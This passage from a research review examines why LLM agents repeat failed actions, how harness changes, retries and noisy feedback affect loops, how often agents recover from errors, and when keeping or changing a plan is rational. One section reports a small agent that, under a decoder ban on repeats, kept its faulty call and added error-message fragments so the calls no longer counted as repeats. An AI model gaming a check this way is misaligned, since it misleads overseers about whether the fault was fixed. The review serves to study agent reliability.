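### What happened when the agent chose its own actions

Gumaan next ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding, allowing up to six actions per task. The repeat rate below is the share of failed actions that exactly matched an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counted as ending in a loop if the agent used all six actions and repeated at least one of them.

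| Treatment of a failed call | Repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also add a "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep the call but ban it during decoding | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Use both the description and the ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

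The harness generates the description from the error type, which it already has. For the wrong argument name in the Dana Bergmann example, the description includes the tool's name and the words "an argument name was not recognised", but not the call itself. Across all six models in the earlier test, this change removed 76 percent of the increase in log-probability. In the free runs it roughly halved the repeat rate, but with only 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

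The decoder ban changes how the software picks tokens and leaves the history unchanged. If the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the software blocks that last token. Banning the first token would also block a corrected call that begins the same way.

The ban clearly reduced repeats, but it did not make the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the agent correctly converted 88 kilometers to miles, then tried to save the result to a file using the expression `str(54.6806)` where the tool required plain text. Under the usual record, it made this faulty call five times. Under the ban, it kept the faulty expression and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the calls no longer counted as repeats even though the agent had not fixed the error.

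With the instruction, the agent solved 14 of the 24 tasks instead of 10, but Gumaan found no clear reduction in repeats. The reason is unclear, though the instruction may have made the agent more careful in general. Besides repeating itself, the agent wrote ordinary prose in 18 percent of its actions, where the harness required a tool call.

### Why deleting the attempt made things worse

Deleting the failed call removes text that the model might copy, but it also returns the context to exactly what it was before the mistake. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so the agent makes the same call again. The harness deletes that call too, and the cycle continues until the agent runs out of actions.

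The repeat rate of 80 percent is about what this process would produce. If the first of six actions succeeds and the second fails, the agent repeats the failed action four times, so four of its five failed actions are repeats.

This result is compatible with the earlier test because the mistakes came from different sources. In the earlier test, Gumaan planted failed calls that the models never produced before those calls entered the history. In the free runs, the agent made each failed call itself because that call was its most likely output in that context. Restoring that context makes the call likely again, even with no earlier failed call to copy.

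Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it, and that the difference must not be the failed call itself. A short description of the failure meets both conditions. Deleting the failed call and sampling randomly could also meet them, although the variation would then come from the decoder rather than the context.

### Tests on larger models

Gumaan's results cover only small models. Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.69 nats in the smallest model to 11.67 in the largest, while the meaning term barely changed. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan rejects this as a forecast because the estimate ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out.

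*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also found that small models benefit little from information about a failure. In code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, showing a model its own failing code, or a trace of the code's execution, helped no more than a placebo of the same form with no useful content.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that writes programs to make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. When a program failed, they reset the scene and let the model try again up to five times. Every condition started from the same 252 failed programs.

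| Prompt for each new attempt | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Guidance on the task, without the failed program | 85.3% |
| Original prompt, with no record of the failure | 68.3% |
| Guidance and the failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The low figure for editing fits the copying account, and the model changed its programs less when it edited them than when it started again. But Aphale and Singh both showed the model the program and changed the instruction, so they could not tell which caused the drop. A request to edit would encourage the model to keep most of the old code.

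The 68.3 percent result shows that retrying without any record can work when the model's output varies between attempts. The reset also helps, since it removes both the record of the failure and its physical effects. Without a reset, an agent that had moved a cube or changed a file would have to retry from that altered state.

The guidance in the most successful condition included rules such as grasping an object before lifting it. Rules chosen for a different type of failure worked just as well, with a recovery rate of 86.1 percent. The improvement therefore seems to come more from general advice about the task than from an accurate diagnosis. The advice still has to suit the task. When the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, a rule to grasp objects at the center lowered recovery from 97.5 to 82.5 percent.

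*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Gumaan's comparison on a larger model. The researchers studied Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls. They selected 150 moments at which the agent had repeated a completed call. They then altered the record of that call and sampled the next action 16 times from each version.

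| What the history contained | Samples that repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and its result | 15.3% |
| A one-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| No record of the call | 43.3% |

Deleting the step from the record produced by far the most repeats, and rewording the call did not help. If copying were the main cause, deletion should have produced the fewest repeats and the original wording the most. The pattern fits an agent that relies on the record, since it has less reason to redo a step it can see was completed. Keeping only the result helped nearly as much, so the agent may not call a tool for information it already has.

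Chen and colleagues deleted successful calls, which leave results the agent can use, while Gumaan deleted failed calls, which leave only a reason to try something else. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B would copy a failed call. It does show that random sampling doesn't prevent repetition when the deleted text was the only evidence that a step was complete.

Even with its full history, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0 percent of runs. In one run that used a summarized history, the agent was counting groups of servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same location each time. The search was reasonable, but the agent needed to mark that server as visited before searching again.

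A program that refused repeated calls and returned their earlier results did not make the agent less likely to attempt them. In 71.3 percent of tasks with this blocker and 69.8 percent without it, the agent proposed a call it had already made. Training was more effective. Chen and colleagues used the agent's own loops as examples of what to avoid and its later, different actions as examples of what to prefer. In runs where the harness summarized long histories, this training reduced the share with a repeat from 57.3 to 6.1 percent.

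Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models would avoid making errors similar to those in an earlier solution if explicitly warned that it was wrong. In most tests, the models were still much less accurate than when they did not see the solution, and their answers to an arithmetic puzzle still resembled it in structure. Gumaan's models were likewise still influenced by earlier text despite an error message.

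There is also direct evidence that copying does not fully explain the repetition in newer models. Pakhomov and colleagues tested gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 and found that one change to the history had the opposite effect from what simple copying predicts.

### When inaccurate feedback reduces loops

If an unhelpful history can keep an agent in a loop, disrupting that history might get it out, even if the new information is false. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) reports results consistent with this from a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. The puzzle has four moving parts, each with two positions, and one part's position can block another. The agent has to discover these hidden connections and move a target part within 20 steps.

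On a physical robot, OpenAI's o1 model solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of every part's position. It reached that success rate after 11 steps with the images and 15 with the description, even though it misjudged the result of an action in about 22 percent of steps with the images and 5 percent with the description.

Zenkri and Brock then tested whether such mistakes could help. In a simulation with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, they reversed the reported outcome of an action with a set probability. If a part had stayed still, for example, the agent might read that the part had moved. The false report went into the agent's record but did not change the puzzle.

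With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3 percent of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 66 percent when 40 percent of the reports were false, then fell as more of them were false. Each noise level had only 30 trials, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

Zenkri and Brock also counted loops, which they defined as a sequence of at least three actions appearing twice in the same trial. About 80 percent of the agent's trials contained a loop when reports were accurate, and the figure was about 26 percent lower at 40 percent noise. Across the experiment, loops and success were negatively correlated (−0.69).

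A likely explanation is that a failed attempt to move a part leaves everything where it was, so an accurate report gives the agent almost the same information as before. A false report changes the context and can lead to a different action. This fits Gumaan's conclusion that something in the context has to change after a failure, although the lockbox experiment does not show whether copying or something else causes the loops.

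Fewer loops correlated with greater success, but the noise may have helped in other ways. The puzzle had only four parts, so almost any extra variety in the agent's choices could lead it to the right sequence. Zenkri and Brock do not treat the higher success rate as evidence of better reasoning, and they note that both models were already out of date.

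## How often errors breed errors in realistic agent tasks

Planted mistakes lower a model's accuracy on running sums and reasoning problems, but those experiments don't show how many failures in ordinary agent work earlier mistakes cause. In ordinary work nobody chooses which runs will contain errors, and hard tasks cause both more errors and more failures. Runs in which one mistake follows another are therefore easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the first mistake caused the second.

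### Failures that look like self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used existing annotations of failed runs on three benchmarks to estimate roughly how many failures resembled self-conditioning. GAIA asks questions that require research with tools, ALFWorld sets household tasks in a text simulation, and WebShop has the agent shop in a simulated online store. The researchers counted runs in which, according to the annotations, the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. These made up about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld.

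In one of the WebShop runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been copying its earlier searches, it may have been sticking to a bad plan, or it may not have known a better way to search. Telling these explanations apart would require rerunning the agent from the same point without its earlier mistakes. The percentages also cover only failed runs, so they leave out runs in which the agent repeated a mistake but still finished the task.

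Such labels also depend on judgment, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much people agree on similar ones. It sorts failures into seven categories, one of which is the accumulation of earlier errors. On a trial set of 40 runs, agreement between human annotators was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories can overlap, so one failed run may count as accumulated error, a forgotten constraint and a false assumption at once.

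Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models gives a well-known early example. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. The cause could be a decline in performance over long contexts, and the repeated actions were not necessarily mistakes.

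Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business, gives a little more evidence on the role of length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested had some runs that went off course because the model misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. These failures did not coincide with the context filling up, so a simple lack of space is an unlikely cause, although accuracy can decline long before a context is full.

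Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of more recent coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In each failed run, annotators marked the point after which the agent never recovered and noted what it mostly did from then on. In 15 percent of failed runs, it kept repeating the same unsuccessful approach. In another 24 percent, it detected that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong problem.

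The Terminal-Bench figure depends heavily on whether the second group counts. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault may try a new repair each time, which is not repetition in the ordinary sense. But Sinha and colleagues included failures in which an agent's earlier output led it to blame the wrong cause. Under a definition that broad, it could be as high as 39 percent instead of 15.

Counting actions avoids some of this judgment. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, the agent made many more tool calls after the first error without recovering in 48.6 percent of failed runs. The count does not show whether those later calls were mistakes, because when a tool is broken, an agent that sensibly tries several alternatives can make as many calls as one that blindly repeats itself.

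### Comparing runs that differ only in their history

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, come closer to measuring cause and effect in a realistic task. They first calculated what share of each history in ordinary ALFWorld runs by Qwen3-8B consisted of failed actions and their error messages. The agent succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7 percent of runs where that share was at least 40 percent.

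Much of that gap could come from the tasks. Harder tasks lead to more failed actions, and an agent that can't solve its task has more time to make them. The researchers therefore stopped unfinished runs a quarter or half of the way through and added one to three failed actions, with their error messages, to the history. They left the simulated house and the number of remaining actions unchanged. For comparison, they added the same number of neutral turns of matching length.

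The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

| Turns added | When added | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter of the way | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Halfway | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter of the way | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Halfway | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
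| 3 | A quarter of the way | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Halfway | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Recorded failures hurt the agent's chances of success beyond the effect of a longer history, but the extra loss was 1.9 to 3.8 points and did not clearly grow with the number of failures. With three added turns, neutral text caused about two-thirds as much total loss as recorded failures.

The gap of 33 points in ordinary runs is much larger, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Three extra failures are few compared with a history that is 40 percent failure. Removing real failures had a larger effect in some cases. Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when the researchers deleted the latest failed turn, and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted the latest two. Those two results come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the history. The experiment that added failures measured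 only whether the agent finished the task, so the added failures may have led to new errors or drawn attention away from useful observations.

Another approach is to compare several runs of the same model on the same task. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times using applications such as email and calendars. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After an agent called a tool outside this list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list too. The pattern was stronger in runs that failed.

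Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. However, using an unusual tool is not necessarily an error, and tools tend to be used together. If most successful runs process a file with a script and one agent opens a spreadsheet program instead, that agent will probably make several spreadsheet calls in a row. The comparison controls for the model and the task but not for the agent's approach, and a single choice of approach could produce a whole series of unusual calls.

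### Retrying after a failed attempt

The effect of past errors could matter most when an agent fails a task and tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a simple model of this. An attempt has T steps and succeeds only if every step does. The error rate per step is ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher rate, ε₁, on every attempt after a failure. The chances that a first attempt and a later attempt succeed are therefore

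p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T.

The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) · [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

The first term covers success on the first attempt, and the second covers a failed first attempt followed by at least one success in the remaining K − 1.

Even a moderate rise in the error rate per step can make a long attempt likely to fail. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 2 percent error rate, so the first attempt succeeds 82 percent of the time. If the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failure, or 14.2 percent, each later attempt succeeds only 22 percent of the time. At least one of three attempts then succeeds about 89 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent if every attempt were as good as the first.

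Yang estimated the ratio of 7.1 from results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. An agent from the company Verdent solved 76.1 percent of the problems in one attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the attempts were independent and all equally likely to succeed, three would have solved 98.6 percent, 17.4 points more than the actual figure. Yang's model matches the actual figure if later attempts succeed only 11.3 percent of the time. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step is 3.4 percent before a failure and 23.9 percent after it.

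Yang chose p₁, the only unknown quantity, to reproduce the only result, so the close match does not test the model. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps. With the same success rates, it would be 3.7 for a one-step task and approach 8 as the number of steps grows.

A more serious difficulty is that the same numbers could arise even if past failures had no influence on later attempts. Out of every 1,000 problems, Verdent's agent solved 761 on the first attempt and 51 more on the next two. The 239 problems it retried were the ones it had just failed, so they were probably harder than average. We would expect a low success rate on them even if the agent remembered nothing.

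Yang's comparison cases show how large this effect can be. An agent called USEagent solved 33.2 percent of problems in one attempt and 49.5 percent in five. If attempts were independent and all problems equally hard, five attempts would have solved 86.7 percent. For another agent, OpenHands, the figures were 26.8 and 44.1 percent, against a prediction of 79.0 percent. Neither agent had its earlier failed attempts in context, yet the predictions were too high by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks, which could also account for the smaller gap of 17.4 points.

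It is also unclear whether Verdent's agent could see its failed attempts. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* counts a problem as solved if the agent solves it within "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue". Yang takes this to mean that the attempts share a context. But Verdent compares the procedure to developers' "iterative trials and rollbacks", and a rollback might remove the failed attempt.

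In practice, whether an agent should clear its context before retrying depends on what else the context contains. Gumaan's small agent repeated failed calls more often when the harness deleted them from the context. Yang concludes that an agent should always clear its context before retrying, but this follows from the assumption in Yang's model that errors become more frequent after a failure.

### Why a falling failure rate does not settle the matter

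The best-known data on long tasks seem to show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, though one might expect the opposite if errors bred errors. The data come from METR, an organization that tests AI models on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person would need. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that an agent's hazard, or risk of failure at each moment, stays about the same throughout a task. He gave up that view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in response to another researcher's analysis.

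The new analysis fits a curve called a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard at time t is proportional to

t^(k−1).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, at which the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles. For humans, k was about 0.37, so the hazard drops by about a third with each doubling.

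The hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable during a run. Suppose that half of the runs fail at a constant rate of 20 percent a step, perhaps because the task is too hard, and the other half at a constant 1 percent. The unreliable runs fail early, so the reliable ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

| Step | Reliable runs, as a share of those still going | Failure rate at this step, all runs together |
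|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 89% | 3.0% |
| 21 | 99% | 1.3% |

The overall failure rate falls to less than a third of its starting value within ten steps, although no run has improved. It can fall even while every run gets worse. If each run's failure rate grew by 5 percent of its current value at every step, it would be 63 percent higher after ten steps, but the overall rate would still drop from 10.5 to about 3.4 percent.

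METR's data are susceptible to this problem because they combine many tasks, some easy for a given model and others almost impossible. Since the time scale is task length, the curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, rather than following individual runs from early steps to late ones. The hazard also refers to failure of the whole task, so errors that the agent repairs do not affect it.

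The same mixture can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting self-conditioning where there is none. Suppose the runs in the example continue after an error, and past errors have no influence on later steps. A run that makes an error on the first step probably belongs to the unreliable half, so it has a 19 percent chance of another error on the second step. A run that gets the first step right has only a 9.5 percent chance of an error on the second. The second-step error rate is therefore twice as high after a first-step error, even though every run's error rate is fixed from the start.

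Many striking figures from real agents don't separate the effect of an earlier error from the difficulty of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an older result for SWE-agent, a coding agent then using GPT-4. Its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent once an edit had failed. The failed edit may have harmed the agent's later attempts, but difficult edits are also more likely to fail both the first time and on later tries.

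### How often agents recover

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates how much recovery matters with a small calculation. At each step, a run without errors has a 3 percent chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about 10 percent of runs are still going after 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 60 percent are still going.

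Agents often recover from their errors in realistic tasks. In the Terminal-Bench study, agents recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9 percent of successful runs by deep-research agents, which search for information and write up the results, though some of those agents may have reached the right answer without noticing the mistake.

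The most detailed figures come from ReInBench, an October 2026 data set built from 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop software (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *When to Intervene?*). Two language models independently looked for errors in each run, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors found, or 52 percent, without outside help. However, the software gave the agents feedback, so in these recoveries the model did not necessarily find its own mistake without any external cue.

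Recovery was usually quick, taking a median of two steps for desktop and browser tasks on the OSWorld benchmark and three for a separate set of web tasks. The slowest recovery took 78 steps. On OSWorld tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4 percent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7 percent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8 percent. Although the tasks were the same, each model made its own errors, so these rates don't compare recovery from identical errors.

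Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps with the next. They paired each resolved error with every later error in the same run. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0 percent of pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, but in only 47.5 percent of pairs where the types differed. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. If so, a history that contains an error and its repair could help the agent, whereas the planted histories in the running-sum task contained uncorrected errors.

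The 76 percent figure is only a correlation, though, and some types of error may be easy to fix. An agent that notices a misplaced word on the screen once will probably notice it again, whether or not it has learned anything. A fairer test would compare these cases with later errors that followed an unresolved error of the same type, but the study does not make that comparison. The figure also includes only cases in which the first recovery did not prevent the agent from making the same type of error again.

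Recovery from errors was related to success on the whole task, but not in a simple way. Duan and colleagues grouped the 727 runs that contained errors by how many errors the agent had resolved.

| Errors resolved during the run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Runs in which the agent resolved only some of its errors did no better than runs in which it resolved none. This may be partly because a single remaining error is often enough to spoil a task. The runs with some errors resolved also probably include harder tasks, since a run needs at least two errors to fall into that group. In addition, an error near the end of a run leaves the agent little time to fix it.

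In Terminal-Bench, successful and failed runs differed in how often the agent responded to visible signs of an error, such as an error message. These signs appeared about equally often in both, in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. When they appeared, the agent responded to at least one in 92 percent of successful runs but only 37 percent of failed ones. Some of this difference is to be expected, because an agent that makes a serious error can hardly succeed without responding to it. Still, in many of the failed runs that contained a warning, the agent carried on as before.

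## When keeping a plan is reasonable and when it is a mistake

An agent may be right to keep its plan after a warning, because the warning may be a false alarm and a new plan takes time to make and carry out. A useful definition of plan anchoring has to exclude cases where keeping the plan is reasonable.

An agent shows plan anchoring if it keeps a plan because the plan is already in its history, even though its observations make changing the plan the better choice after accounting for the drawbacks of the change. An agent that would misread the evidence even without an earlier plan has a different problem. For a belief, the drawbacks of changing course don't matter, only whether the agent's confidence has changed as much as the evidence warrants.

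### A worked decision

Suppose an agent plans to collect sales figures from a company's online data service, and the plan has a 90 percent chance of still working. Finishing the plan takes 5 more steps, while making and carrying out a new one takes 12. If the service has closed, the agent finds out only after the 5 steps and then must spend 12 more on a new plan.

A request to the service now times out. If a timeout is twice as likely when the service has closed as when it is running, the odds that the plan works fall from 9:1 to 9:2, a probability of 82 percent. If the agent instead finds a closure notice, which is fifty times as likely when the service has closed, the odds fall to 9:50, a probability of 15 percent.

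If q is the chance that the plan works, keeping it takes an average of

5 + 12(1 − q)

steps. This is less than 12 when q is above 5/12, or about 42 percent.

| What the agent has seen | Chance that the plan works | Average steps if it keeps the plan | Steps if it replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 90% | 6.2 | 12 |
| A timeout | 82% | 7.2 | 12 |
| A notice of closure | 15% | 15.2 | 12 |

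An agent that keeps the plan in both cases is right after the timeout and wrong after the notice. Weak evidence can also add up. Three independent observations as strong as the timeout would leave a 53 percent chance that the plan works, and a fourth would lower it to 36 percent. An agent that dismissed each observation separately would wrongly keep the plan after the fourth.

The 42 percent threshold depends on how many steps each choice would take. If a new plan took only 6 steps, the threshold would be 83 percent, and a single timeout would be just enough to justify replanning. If instead carrying on with a broken plan did damage that took 100 steps to undo, the agent would need to be about 94 percent sure of the original plan to keep it. The steps the agent has already taken matter only because they reduce the number remaining.

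An agent's choice also reveals little about its beliefs. One that ignored the timeout completely would still make the right decision.

### Anchoring in human judgment

The word "anchoring" comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used it for the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that saw 10 and 45 in a group that saw 65.

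The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from the result.

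*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between high and low anchors. It also finds evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. The famous wheel example is therefore less secure than its fame suggests, and Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy made no difference may not hold generally.

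The multiplication study resembles an agent's situation more closely than the wheel study does, since an agent also starts from its own earlier work. The number from the wheel is irrelevant to the question about the United Nations, so any influence it has is an error. An agent's plan, however, usually rests on evidence and should influence what the agent does next, so an experimenter has to work out how much influence is too much. Changing a plan can also waste finished work, while changing an estimate does not.

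Another bias that Tversky and Kahneman discuss, conservatism, is a closer parallel because it concerns new evidence. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of them one color, and someone draws 12 red and 8 white. The odds are 16 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, but people typically give much less extreme odds. An agent that read the notice of closure and lowered its confidence from 90 to only 70 percent would make the same kind of error and wrongly keep its plan. This similarity in behavior doesn't show that people and language models go wrong for the same reason.

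### Why commitment has value

The philosophical case for keeping plans starts with the time it takes to think. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the world can change while an agent deliberates. A plan reduces deliberation by letting the agent ignore options that conflict with it, but only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering the plan. They conclude that plans should be "reasonably stable" but not irrevocable. Bratman adds in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that agents also need stable plans to coordinate with each other.

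Bratman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that plans to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube. If Rosie arrives to find that someone has just turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because adjusting the contrast is far cheaper than replacing the tube. If it finds a slightly better spare tube on site, the right choice depends on how long comparing the two would take. If the comparison would keep Rosie from important work, it should fit the tube it brought. A well-designed agent will sometimes keep an inferior plan in this way, and Bratman and colleagues don't consider that a fault.

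One proposal is a quick check that decides which new options deserve full deliberation. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains why such a check can't be perfect. It has to take much less computation than deliberation, and if a check that quick always predicted the result, deliberation would be unnecessary. An agent that uses one will therefore sometimes miss a change that was worth making, so one bad decision to carry on is weak evidence of a bad policy. Cariani also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it, because an agent can reconsider and rightly decide to continue.

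How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its surroundings change. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simulated agent that scores points by filling holes on a grid while new holes appear. Cautious agents reconsidered their target at every tick, bold agents finished with one target before considering another, and a third type reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

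So no fixed level of persistence is right everywhere. But Cariani objects that reconsidering a plan on a schedule based only on time ignores what has changed. An agent heading for one hole should not stop for another worth slightly more, but it should reconsider if a much more valuable one appears.

### Repair, replan or abandon

An agent that knows its plan has failed need not discard all of it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when it should repair the plan, start again or give up the goal. The main quantity is effective depth, d, which is the share of the remaining actions that have failed or that depend on one that has. If n actions remain, the three choices are worth

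repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·n·δ_R(d)

replan: V − c_P − σ·n·δ_P

abandon: W.

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ(d) is how much worse a repaired plan would be. c_R(d) and c_P are the penalties for repairing and replanning. Each δ is how much of the plan changes per remaining action, and σ is how much each unit of change burdens the people or programs that rely on the plan. W is the value of the alternative to continuing, such as handing the task to a person.

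As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort and produces a worse plan, while replanning takes the same effort at any depth. The best policy is therefore to repair the plan if the damage is shallower than some threshold and replan if it is deeper. If σ is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth. If a fresh plan is worth less than W, the agent should repair the old plan when repair is worth more than W and otherwise abandon the goal.

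The threshold is about 32 percent of the remaining plan when nobody relies on the plan, using the example values from several of Tewari's figures, which include 30 remaining actions and a task worth 40. It rises to about 65 percent if each unit of change imposes a loss of 0.25 on others. These numbers are illustrations rather than measurements of real agents.

Whether to keep a plan also depends on how its actions are linked. If one of 30 actions fails at random and each depends on the one before, the agent has to recheck 15.5 actions on average, or 52 percent of the plan. If the plan consists of three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5 actions, or 18 percent. With a threshold of 32 percent, an agent facing average damage would make a new plan for the single chain but only repair the plan with separate chains.

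An agent can easily overlook these dependencies. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels and filtered them by location, then by rating. The user now asks for a hotel near the airport. The required rating hasn't changed, but the list of well-rated hotels is out of date because it came from the old location. Chowdhury also tested simple policies on travel-planning tasks. When the policy was to start again, 43 percent of the work repeated earlier work that was still valid, while reusing every earlier result gave a wrong answer in all 360 cases where the user had replaced a preference.

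An agent has less reason to keep its plan when replanning takes almost no time or effort, as may be the case for a language model that can write a plan in seconds. In the theory, an agent should replan after every disturbance if replanning takes no time or effort and nobody relies on its plan. An agent still has a reason to keep its plan if a manager has approved it or other agents are waiting for the agent's work.

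Tewari also considers plans that suffer repeated disruptions. When every revision uses resources, the best policy sometimes keeps a somewhat outdated plan that the agent would not choose if starting fresh. Evidence that a fresh agent would choose differently therefore doesn't establish plan anchoring by itself. Repairs also leave what Tewari calls patch debt, which makes a much-repaired plan less efficient to run. Once that lost efficiency outweighs the resources saved by repairing, the agent should rebuild the plan.

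Checking the damage before deciding is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. In the data-service example, a perfect check would save an average of 0.9 steps after the timeout and 1.1 after the notice of closure. It would save 2.9 if the plan had a 42 percent chance of working. An agent should therefore check most readily when the choice is close.

The theory assumes that repair takes steadily more work as the damage gets deeper, and that repairing a completely ruined plan is no better than starting again. It also assumes that each repair adds to patch debt, though Tewari notes that a repair which tidies up the plan could reduce it. The calculation of dependencies overstates the damage when a failed action has a ready substitute. Tewari checked the results by computer but ran no experiments on agents. For plan anchoring, the larger gap is that the basic model starts with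 an agent that already knows something has failed and how deep the damage is, whereas an agent that anchors may never find this out.

### Changing plans too easily

The opposite error is to change a plan on evidence too weak to justify the extra work. An agent that replanned after the single timeout would take 12 steps instead of an average of 7.2. Bratman and colleagues call an agent overly cautious if it too often reconsiders without benefit, and overly bold if it too often keeps a plan it should have reconsidered. Adjusting an agent to avoid one error raises the risk of the other.

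In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in a language model. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, explore a network of connected points and play a survival game similar to Minecraft. They instructed it to make a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. In both tasks, an intermediate frequency worked better than either extreme.

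Planning at every step used more computation and led to worse results. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this partly to instability. An agent that keeps making inconsistent plans retraces its steps or switches back and forth between goals. Under their rule, an agent replans when the expected improvement outweighs the added computation, time and instability. They expect a new plan to help more after a surprising observation.

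An agent can also commit too heavily to a plan before it has seen any evidence against it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that guessed missing facts so they could plan all the way to the goal with agents that planned only from what they had observed. Success rates were similar, but the agents that didn't guess generally had fewer failed attempts and made more calls to the model. Whether guessing is a mistake depends on how serious a failed attempt is.

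### What an experiment has to control

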